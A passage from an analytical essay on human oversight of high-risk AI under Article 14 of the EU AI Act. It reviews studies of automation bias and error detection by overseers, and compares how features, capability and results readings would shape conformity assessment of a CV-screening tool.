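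The evidence comes from people looking for objects in images, and it may not transfer fully to people checking recommendations. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with large effects were overrepresented. The criterion shifted more when participants learned after each case whether they were right, and recruiters rarely get such feedback. But the criterion can also shift without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. In the main part of the experiment, they received no feedback but knew how common cancerous cells were. When only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones. A recruiter who knows that the tool is usually right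 could become similarly reluctant to report an error.

Planted errors can also improve the detection of real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10 per cent of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to the students' impression that Ts were more common. In later experiments, the improvement depended on how often the extra trials contained the target letter.

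Some airports already use the same technique in daily work. Their screening software projects fictitious weapons into images of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. An employer could plant errors in the CV-screening tool throughout its use, as long as none affects a real applicant. A trial with planted errors is a fair test of the product if the provider builds this feature into it. Otherwise, the hit rate may fall once the tool is on the market. If the planted errors are all obvious, such as a nurse recommended for a welding job, recruiters may get better at catching those but still miss subtler ones.

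### What override rates can and cannot show

Employers can easily count how often recruiters override the tool, because the software can record each override. In the CV-screening example, the override rate was 0.3 per cent before the redesign and 3.9 per cent after it. The increase does not show that oversight improved, because the rate combines hits and false alarms. The 394 overrides after the redesign could have included all 200 errors, leaving 194 wrong decisions, or none of them, leaving 594. As Ahn (2026) notes in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of desirable oversight, and reviewers should examine individual cases as well as such figures.

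A low override rate is more informative if the employer knows how often the tool is wrong. The recruiters made only 30 reversals before the redesign, so they caught at most 30 of the 200 errors, or 15 per cent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, likewise recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing.

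The paper also proposes that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. For a sample of applicants, a recruiter could decide whom to interview and then look at the tool's recommendation. The employer would learn how often she disagrees with the tool and how often she then abandons her own view. These rates show how much the tool influences her, but the employer would need the ground truth to know whether she was right to change her mind.

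### Measuring without ground truth

In real recruitment, unlike in the CV-screening example, nobody has a list of the correct answers. An employer can observe how well its hires perform, but it usually never learns how rejected applicants would have done. Later results are therefore least likely to reveal wrongful rejections, the errors that matter most to applicants.

Planting errors avoids part of the problem, because the tester knows what has been changed. The provider could take an application that clearly meets the requirements, delete a qualification from the data the tool receives, and check whether the recruiter notices that the resulting rejection is wrong. This measures how well recruiters detect that kind of fault, but not how well they detect errors the tester did not think of.

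Testers can also measure something narrower than whether an applicant is suitable. In a worked example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A tester can check a transcript against the recording, whereas it is debatable whether an applicant deserves a score of 70. A trial could therefore measure whether hiring managers notice faulty transcripts and disregard the scores based on them.

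For broader judgments, a provider could ask a panel of experienced recruiters to decide each case and treat the majority view as correct. This works if their individual mistakes are fairly independent and each recruiter is right more often than wrong. If each recruiter recognises a certain kind of wrongful rejection only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three independent recruiters will recognise it 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of seven only 29 per cent. The test would then usually record a false alarm when an overseer correctly reversed such a rejection.

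Epping and colleagues observed this problem when cancerous cells were rare. The average student missed more than half of them, so majority votes among seven students did worse than individual students. The researchers then ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where they kept cancerous cells at 20 per cent of the unlabelled images. When they raised the share of cancerous cells in the images with feedback from 20 to 50 per cent, people missed fewer of the rare cells. A provider that relies on an expert panel could train it on a balanced set of cases. It should also hide the tool's recommendations from the experts, since a panel that shares the overseers' automation bias would mark their misses as correct.

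Fairness is harder, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether there was an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring case from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. In it, a provider states that its tool selects every group at a rate at least 80 per cent as high as that of the most successful group. This is the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from US employment practice. An overseer then finds that the tool has selected 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result counts as unfair by the provider's own standard.

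In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, three of ten women and four of ten men receive an interview. With so few people, this difference is weak evidence. If every applicant had an independent 35 per cent chance of an interview, the numbers of women and men invited would differ by at least one about four times in five. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same difference in rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but it would not show why the groups differed.

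Now suppose that the job legally requires a licence, that only three of the women and four of the men hold one, and that the tool selected exactly those seven. An overseer who reports unfairness scores a hit under the four-fifths rule, but the same report is a false alarm if the standard is that equally qualified applicants must have equal chances. Her hit rate therefore depends on which standard someone else chose before the trial began.

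The law does not make that choice for the provider. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, but a crude test that flags some harmless practices and misses some suspect ones. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an overseer who protects applicants' fundamental rights need not follow the provider's threshold and has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which relies less on statistics and more on context. An overseer might therefore be right to disagree with the answer key.

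A recruiter who sees one applicant at a time cannot detect a gap between selection rates, because the gap appears only across many applicants. Gaube and colleagues assign this kind of monitoring to people who look at the system's results over many cases. The unit of measurement for these overseers is therefore a set of results covering many applicants. To show that they catch more than 80 per cent of unfair patterns, a provider would need at least 14 sets with an unfair pattern, plus fair sets to measure false alarms.

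A provider can still run a meaningful trial if it chooses its fairness standard in advance, explains the choice and reports how the results would change under a plausible alternative. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without a concrete standard, a provider could justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

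## What experiments show about oversight features and caught errors

The features reading would be easier to defend if overseers who have the features listed in Article 14(4) reliably caught more errors. The direct test is to give one group a feature, withhold it from another and compare how many errors each catches. Many experiments instead give everyone the same features and compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive correct advice. That design shows whether errors get through despite the features, but not how many more would get through without them.

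### The evidence up to 2024, and since

In 2022 Ben Green criticised policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, arguing that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect. A 2024 meta-analysis of earlier experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Gaube and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs, and Green for the point that some oversight may be humanly impossible.

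Later work has mostly agreed. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes the problem to how people interact with highly reliable systems, not to faulty AI. Gaube and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Tobias Rieger and others on why highly reliable decision aids often lead to poor performance, both when discussing overseers who miss errors and when discussing those who introduce them.

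These comparisons test for synergy, which Article 14 does not require. Part of the shortfall may come from people using good advice too little. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and they consistently made less than the best possible use of the aid. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that showing radiologists an AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, even though both could be based on the same shadow on a scan.

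### Professionals using a discriminatory hiring tool

The experiment closest to the CV-screening example comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and played a game about repaying a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

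One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third received them from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They showed the group how important each characteristic was to the model and how it graded each applicant, and left the choice to the professionals. An inspector applying a design test would find features relevant to points (a), (c) and (d) of Article 14(4), and a warning close to what point (b) seems to require.

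The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without a model favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair model showed no preference for women, but were no less biased over nationality. Those who used the discriminatory model favoured men.

However, the professionals often did not follow the system's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithmic advice, rather than automation bias. Overseers can therefore disregard much of a system's advice and still let its discrimination influence their decisions.

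No group saw the generic model without the warning and the grades, so these features may have helped somewhat. The pay scheme also complicates the result because it rewarded choosing the strongest performer, and the generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91.3 per cent against 84.5). Professionals who knowingly followed the generic model were doing what they were paid to do. This makes the study a weaker test of whether people can recognise discrimination, but arguably a more realistic model of a workplace. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override.

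### The power to override

Overseers may leave an error in place even when it is obvious and they are free to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, and they could enter any mark they chose. The fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark.

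| Error in the original mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points away from the fair mark. On average, a large part of the error remained whether the mark was attributed to AI or to a colleague. For harsh marks, the AI label left teachers further from the fair mark. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the increase at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the distance under the colleague label. For lenient marks, the difference between labels was not statistically significant.

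If recruiters behave the same way, they will be most reluctant to correct a tool when it wrongly rejects someone. The study did not cover hiring, so this is an extrapolation. The task was also easy, with a checklist that revealed the answer. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue in real grading could either increase reliance on the AI or prompt more independent judgment.

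The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The provider controls part of that effort. If a recruiter can accept a rejection with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, the tool has an override function, but its design discourages people from using it.

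Written reasons for overrides could still help an employer detect discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. The provider could reduce the conflict by asking for a short reason in a sample of cases, including some where the recruiter accepts the recommendation.

### Warnings, training and experience

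In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who received a warning were no less inclined to follow the model, which gives providers little reason to rely on one. Longer training does not guarantee protection against over-reliance either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

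The doctors given error-free recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those given some flawed ones. The second figure includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the second group did as well on those three as the first group did overall, it was right in about 62 per cent of the cases with flawed advice.

Every participant in the trial had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice would have done better with none. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports a similar conclusion from another study, whose researchers think that good AI and brief training are not enough to keep patients and passengers safe.

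Professional experience seems to offer more protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
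|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to be right as the least experienced, although even the most experienced got most of these cases wrong. A provider that tested its product only on cases the AI got right would conclude that experience hardly mattered.

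*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, found an even stronger effect. Residents at the higher level of radiological training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level (odds ratio 0.09). But only 20 residents took part, and they read text descriptions instead of images. Both studies concern knowledge of the job, which a training module on automation bias cannot provide.

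### Explanations

An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. They chose less accurately when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were much more likely to make accurate decisions with correct AI support, but were less accurate with incorrect support than they had been without any.

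Other evidence is more favourable. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited online crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether an offender would reoffend. Domain experts doing tasks that matched their real work showed much weaker signs of the bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants in the earlier studies had no incentive to review the recommendations properly.

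That is a fair criticism of studies with lay participants, but it cannot explain all the results. The teachers and radiologists were working on tasks from their own professions and many of them still let errors through, so expertise may reduce the problem without removing it.

The subject of an explanation may also matter. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found a benefit from telling people where the AI was weak. The EDPS points out that explanation tools usually clarify routine decisions and may not reveal a model's limits in unusual cases, where overseers are most needed. For the CV-screening tool, "rejected because no welding certificate was found" explains one output, while "this tool often misreads foreign certificates" describes a weakness and gives the recruiter a reason to open the file.

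The finding by Rieger and colleagues supports one of the features listed in Article 14(4), because point (a) already requires that overseers be enabled to understand the system's limitations. However, the finding concerns the joint performance of people and AI, not the share of errors caught. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also knew of a weakness, but this did not make them more cautious, possibly because a general warning about discrimination gave them no way to tell which of the 12 recommendations to distrust.

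### Confidence displays

The EDPS recommends confidence scores to help overseers assess how reliable an output is. A well-calibrated score, which is high only when the system is usually right, should help a recruiter decide where to spend her time. The risk is that she will miss errors the system makes with high confidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

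An older and much smaller study suggests that people use a system differently when they believe it is never wrong. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber asked 36 people to detect financial fraud using a system that highlighted important information. They told some groups that the system was 100, 90 or 80 per cent reliable, and did not tell another group how reliable it was. Only the group that believed it was 100 per cent reliable followed it systematically.

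If reviewers put less effort into checking confident outputs, this would also affect how a provider should design a trial. Suppose that half of the CV-screening tool's 200 errors have a high confidence score, and that recruiters catch 5 per cent of these and 60 per cent of the rest. Their hit rate in use is then 32.5 per cent. In a trial with 100 planted errors, 90 of them with a low score, the same recruiters would catch 54.5 per cent. The provider should therefore match the share of high-confidence errors in the trial to their share in use, and report the hit rates for high-confidence and low-confidence errors separately.

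### Mistaken assumptions about overseers

Experiments usually give participants clear instructions and permission to disagree. An EDPS paper describes what can happen in workplaces without these conditions. It lists assumptions about human oversight that the EDPS considers mistaken and illustrates each with a real case. Five of the assumptions concern the overseers or their means of intervening.

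| Mistaken assumption | Why it may be wrong | Example given by the EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it | When the UK exams regulator standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm |
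| They have suitable means to override | The interface may be unclear or slow, or favour automation over manual input | Polish job advisers could override a profiling system, but had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides |
| They know what to do | Organisations often give no clear rules on when to step in | Judges and police in the Basque Country reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that assesses the risk of partner violence |
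| They are able to do it | People are bad at taking over suddenly after long passive monitoring | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| They have fitting intentions | Their targets may reward something other than reducing risk | Australian staff issued automated welfare debt notices without proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy |

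These are cases of known failure, so they do not show how often oversight fails, and not all of them involve AI. The EDPS also states that its paper offers no legal interpretation. The cases are still useful for Article 14 because much of what went wrong happened outside the interface. For example, the Polish advisers had a formal power to override, but their managers could make that power useless in practice.

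The EDPS also rejects the assumption that oversight can make up for a system's defects. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. IBM relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. A provider that counts on overseers to reduce a residual risk under Article 9 makes the same kind of assumption.

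*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which motivated experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The study did not measure how many errors each approach caught, so its findings are more useful for choosing designs to test than for proving that a design works.

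### Consequences for the three readings

The discriminatory model in the Joint Research Centre's experiment came with most of the listed features, but its bias still carried over into the professionals' decisions. Under a features reading, the oversight could nevertheless be certified as effective if a provider sold the model with suitable documents and a way to stop using it.

The features reading may still be legally correct, because lawmakers sometimes adopt rules that work badly. Its supporters can also reply that a vague warning is not a "suitable" feature. But an inspector cannot tell from the documents whether an explanation helps recruiters notice errors or reassures them about wrong recommendations, so judging whether the explanation is suitable requires evidence about users, as it did for the infusion system's override button.

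The capability reading has a different problem, because performance varies so much with the overseer and the task. Suppose that recruiters' hit rates varied with experience as the radiologists' accuracy did, from 45.5 per cent for the most experienced to 19.8 per cent for the least. If four out of five recruiters in a provider's trial came from the most experienced group and the rest from the least, the hit rate would be about 40 per cent. If deployers assigned the opposite mix, it would be about 25 per cent, and the trial would have overstated the hit rate in use because its recruiters were more experienced.

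The error rates in these experiments are also artificial. The share of wrong advice ranged from about a quarter for the radiologists to 100 per cent for the teachers, compared with 2 per cent for the CV-screening tool. Given the low-prevalence effect, overseers might catch an even smaller share of errors in normal use. Most of these experiments were short, so they provide little evidence of how someone performs after six months of recommendations that are nearly always right.

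A provider can address some of this by testing representative overseers in realistic conditions. The researchers quoted by Ohio State News recommend evaluating people and algorithms together, including when the technology performs poorly. Comparing error detection with and without an oversight feature may also be more reliable than measuring a single detection rate. If recruiters catch twice as many errors with a description of the tool's weaknesses as without one, that advantage may remain in a busier office even if both rates fall. It may not, though, because among the teachers the effect of the AI label depended on the direction of the error.

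Supporters of the results reading can argue that only data from real use captures all these influences. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) say in their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, that the experts and policymakers they consulted stressed real-world outcomes over "mere rule compliance". The report recommends monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together, because testing the AI alone will not reveal the biases that overseers add.

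But the same influences make it hard to blame the provider for a poor result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. They did not find selective adherence, the tendency to follow algorithmic advice when it fits one's existing beliefs. They suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias. If so, events in the news can change overseers' performance even when the product stays the same.

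## How conformity assessment differs under each reading

Before the CV-screening tool goes on sale, an assessor has to decide whether it meets Article 14 and record the reasons. A list of features is weak evidence of how well recruiters will oversee the tool, but trials with recruiters cost money, and data from real use does not exist yet. The evidence the assessor records therefore depends on how they read the article.

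### Who carries out the assessment

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of most Annex III systems, including those used in employment and education, follow a procedure called internal control, in which no outside body takes part. The CV-screening tool is one of these systems.

Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider first verifies that its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the Section 2 requirements, including Article 14. Finally, it verifies that its development process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity. The provider writes the documentation itself, and no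 one else examines it before the tool is sold.

The rule is stricter for biometric systems, whose providers may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt in place of such standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. If neither exists for human oversight when the rules start to apply, providers will not be able to use internal control. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

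A regulated product goes through the assessment its own legislation prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added. The infusion system is a medical device, so a notified body for medical devices would examine its override button along with its pump and software. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), of Germany's accreditation body, mapped these sectoral procedures for the first time. They found that several include no mandatory audit of the quality management system. The Digital Omnibus, which lawmakers adopted after the article was finished, closes much of this gap by requiring an assessment of the quality management system for AI in these products and applying the AI Act's rules on periodic audits.

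Jacobs and colleagues identify another gap that has not been closed. Most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, so AI in them does not count as high-risk. Custom-made diagnostic software could therefore fall outside Article 14 even if a wrong output could kill the patient.

The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to other Annex III systems without proposing a new law. When doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented or minimised risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. If self-assessed oversight proved poor, the Commission could eventually require notified bodies to assess hiring tools.

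### What the provider has to document

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output, and a detailed description of those measures. A provider that favours the features reading can do this easily by explaining why a tool that makes recommendations needs an explanation panel and an override button, then describing both.

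The entry on testing is harder to reconcile with that approach. The provider must document the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements" in Section 2. Article 14 is in that section, and the drafters evidently thought that compliance with at least some of those other requirements could be measured. This only modestly supports the capability reading, because the list applies "as applicable" and does not require a metric for every requirement.

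The provider must also include its test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Because Annex IV requires all the reports, a provider that repeats a trial until it passes must also report the failures. In the smallest trial described earlier, recruiters pass by catching all 14 planted errors, and recruiters whose true hit rate is only 80 per cent have a 4.4 per cent chance of doing so. If the provider ran that trial five times, the chance of at least one pass would rise to about 20 per cent.

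Where no harmonised standard applies, as with Article 14 today, the provider must describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead.

### What a notified body may test

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It may ask for further evidence or tests. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can get access to the trained model only after exhausting other reasonable ways to verify conformity. The body either issues a certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing one, and it may test the system again during later audits.

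These provisions allow tests of people using a system as well as tests of its software. If the provider of a face-matching system documents its two-person confirmation screen but has never watched anyone use it, a notified body could ask for a trial in which pairs of trained checkers review a set of matches, some of them false. The body would have little reason to ask under the features reading, since the screen exists and works, but under the capability reading it would be failing in its task if it did not ask for some evidence of this kind. The same power to require tests applies to regulated products, so a notified body could time nurses as they try to reach the infusion system's override button.

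It is less certain whether notified bodies have the staff for this. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers to accredit assessors for Annex VII under a standard for organisations that certify products, because the procedure goes beyond auditing a management system. But an organisation can be competent to certify products without having anyone who knows how to run an experiment with people.

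### Three files for the CV-screening tool

The three readings would produce different files for the same tool.

| | Features reading | Capability reading | Results reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Inventory of controls, screenshots, manual and training module | Report of a trial with representative recruiters | Forecast of the errors recruiters will catch in use |
| Pass mark | Every suitable feature is present, working and documented | Hit rate and false-alarm rate that the provider set before the trial | Share of errors caught at customers' workplaces |
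| Can the provider know before sale whether it has passed? | Yes | Yes, within the trial's margin of error | No |

A provider could assemble the first file in a few days from material it already has. The file would contain the manual page that explains the confidence score, but no evidence that 70 of 100 trained recruiters misread the score.

The second file starts with decisions the provider has to make before the trial. The provider might choose recruiters from outside the company, with the same mix of experience as its customers' staff, and give them three minutes per application. It might require a hit rate above 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. It would plant several kinds of error, including some that the tool makes with high confidence, and report the raw counts. If the recruiters failed, it would redesign the interface and test again.

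Under internal control, the provider sets the pass mark for its own trial. A provider that expected its recruiters to catch 20 per cent of errors could set the mark at 15 per cent and pass. The trial is therefore weak evidence of effective oversight unless the file also justifies the pass mark, most naturally in terms of the residual risk the provider has accepted under Article 9.

The readings also differ on when the provider has to repeat the assessment. The Act requires a new one after a substantial modification, which includes an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Section 2 requirements. Suppose an update adds a "match score" next to the confidence score. Under the features reading, compliance with Article 14 is unaffected, because every control is still there. Under the capability reading, the system may no longer comply if recruiters confuse the two scores, and the provider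 can find out only by testing recruiters.

### Why the results file cannot be finished before sale

A provider cannot know before sale how many errors recruiters will catch in use. Under the results reading, it could therefore honestly declare only a provisional judgement, which later data would confirm or refute. A notified body could perhaps express such a judgement, because an Annex VII certificate may state conditions for its validity. The CV-screening tool instead goes through internal control, which has no equivalent to these conditions.

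A supporter of the results reading could answer that real use can begin before sale. The Act lets providers test Annex III systems in real-world conditions before marketing them, alone or with prospective deployers, and the European Union has extended this option to many regulated products. The provider could run the tool at one employer for three months and count the errors that the recruiters catch. This would probably be better evidence than a laboratory trial, because the recruiters would have their usual workload and managers.

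But the pilot gives results for only one employer. To conclude anything about the next customer, the provider has to argue that the recruiters and conditions in the pilot were typical. It is then using the pilot as evidence of capability, meaning what representative overseers can do.

The technical documentation does cover the period after sale, since it must include the provider's post-market monitoring plan. But the provider can complete that plan by the day of sale, whereas under the outcome-based reading, compliance would depend on the data collected under it.

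### Checklists and trials as compliance tools

In a 2025 position paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues place the possible methods on a continuum from simple checklists to empirical tests of oversight. The paper is short and has no new data, but it clearly explains the drawbacks of both extremes.

The sample checklist turns Article 14 into statements that an auditor can tick, including that the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, that the overseer has had adequate training to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and that a stop button exists. Such a list is cheap and familiar to auditors, but an organisation can complete it without reducing any risk. It is also hard to know where the list should stop, because an auditor could keep adding items about the overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift.

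The sample would also be hard for providers to use, because only the item about the stop button describes the product. The other two describe a particular overseer, whom the deployer will choose after the sale. The provider would have to reword them as statements such as "the training module covers automation bias", which would not describe any overseer.

Trials avoid this by measuring performance directly. They can also compare designs, for example by giving different groups of recruiters different explanations. But trials require expertise, and it is unclear when to repeat them after an update or a change of personnel. Langer and colleagues also object that trials are expensive and that their findings may not hold in other settings. A reliable conclusion about one type of explanation, for example, may require many studies and a meta-analysis.

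The cost objection is serious but easy to exaggerate. The largest trial in the earlier example had 4,500 cases, which take 225 hours at three minutes each. If recruiters cost €40 an hour, their time comes to €9,000, and designing and analysing the trial might cost several times that. A vendor with hundreds of customers could afford this, but a start-up with three might not, especially if it had to repeat the trial for hospitals, banks and factories. The European Union lets small and medium-sized companies submit simplified documentation, but they must still meet the same requirements.

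The objection about changes of personnel is weaker when applied to providers. Under the capability reading, a provider does not need to run a new trial whenever the recruiters at its customers' companies change, as long as the new recruiters resemble the people it tested. Such changes happen every week, so no provider could run a trial for each one.

Langer and colleagues expect that, without clear standards, small businesses in particular will remain unsure whether they comply, and think this could discourage them from using AI.

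As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and adding a trial if the results are not clear enough. This would save money, but unclear results are a doubtful trigger. The CV-screening tool with the misread confidence score would pass every item on the checklist, so it would never be tested in a trial. A better trigger might be how far the provider relies on overseers to keep the residual risk acceptable. A provider that relies on recruiters to catch 160 of 200 errors would then need a trial, while one whose tool is safe enough without human checks would need only inspection and a small usability test.

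### Two checklists in practice

The oversight guide by Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), ends with a list of 32 documents that can help show compliance. Twenty are for the provider, eleven for the deployer and one for both. Sixteen form eight pairs, in which the deployer states its requirements on a subject such as risk management, data or cybersecurity, and the provider supplies manuals describing how the system meets them. Eight more are manuals for the interface through which the deployer monitors those same subjects. The remaining eight concern governance, the system's level of autonomy, the mechanism for interrupting it, and a feature the agency calls "forced error".

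In forced-error mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its users trust it too much. In AESIA's example, an insulin pump system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it to test and train its staff before the system goes live. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake. That rules out the airport method of planting false cases in daily work, even though a careful design could prevent those cases from affecting real patients and applicants.

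Forced error is a good outcome test because it checks both detection and correction. Yet the matching item in the list of documents covers only manuals that describe the function. A provider could complete all 32 items without recording how any doctor responded to a wrong dose. Adding the results of the provider's own forced-error test would be a small change, because the agency already envisages using the mode during testing.

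The second example is specific to hiring. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which Italian researchers wrote with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. Developers answer the questions with evidence, and the compliance team must be satisfied on every item. In a worked example on scoring applicants, the question about Article 14 is what information and interpretability tools the provider supplies so that overseers can interpret the outputs properly.

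The paper says that recruiters should understand a score well enough to detect errors or biased reasoning and potentially override the recommendation. This aim is close to the capability reading, but the evidence the paper suggests is the output of the explanation techniques, such as a display of which parts of a CV affected the score. That output shows that an explanation exists, but not that a recruiter understood it. The toolkit sets a stricter standard for data. One of its questions on Article 10 is whether the test data represents the real context of use, and a provider could usefully ask the same about the people in its trial.

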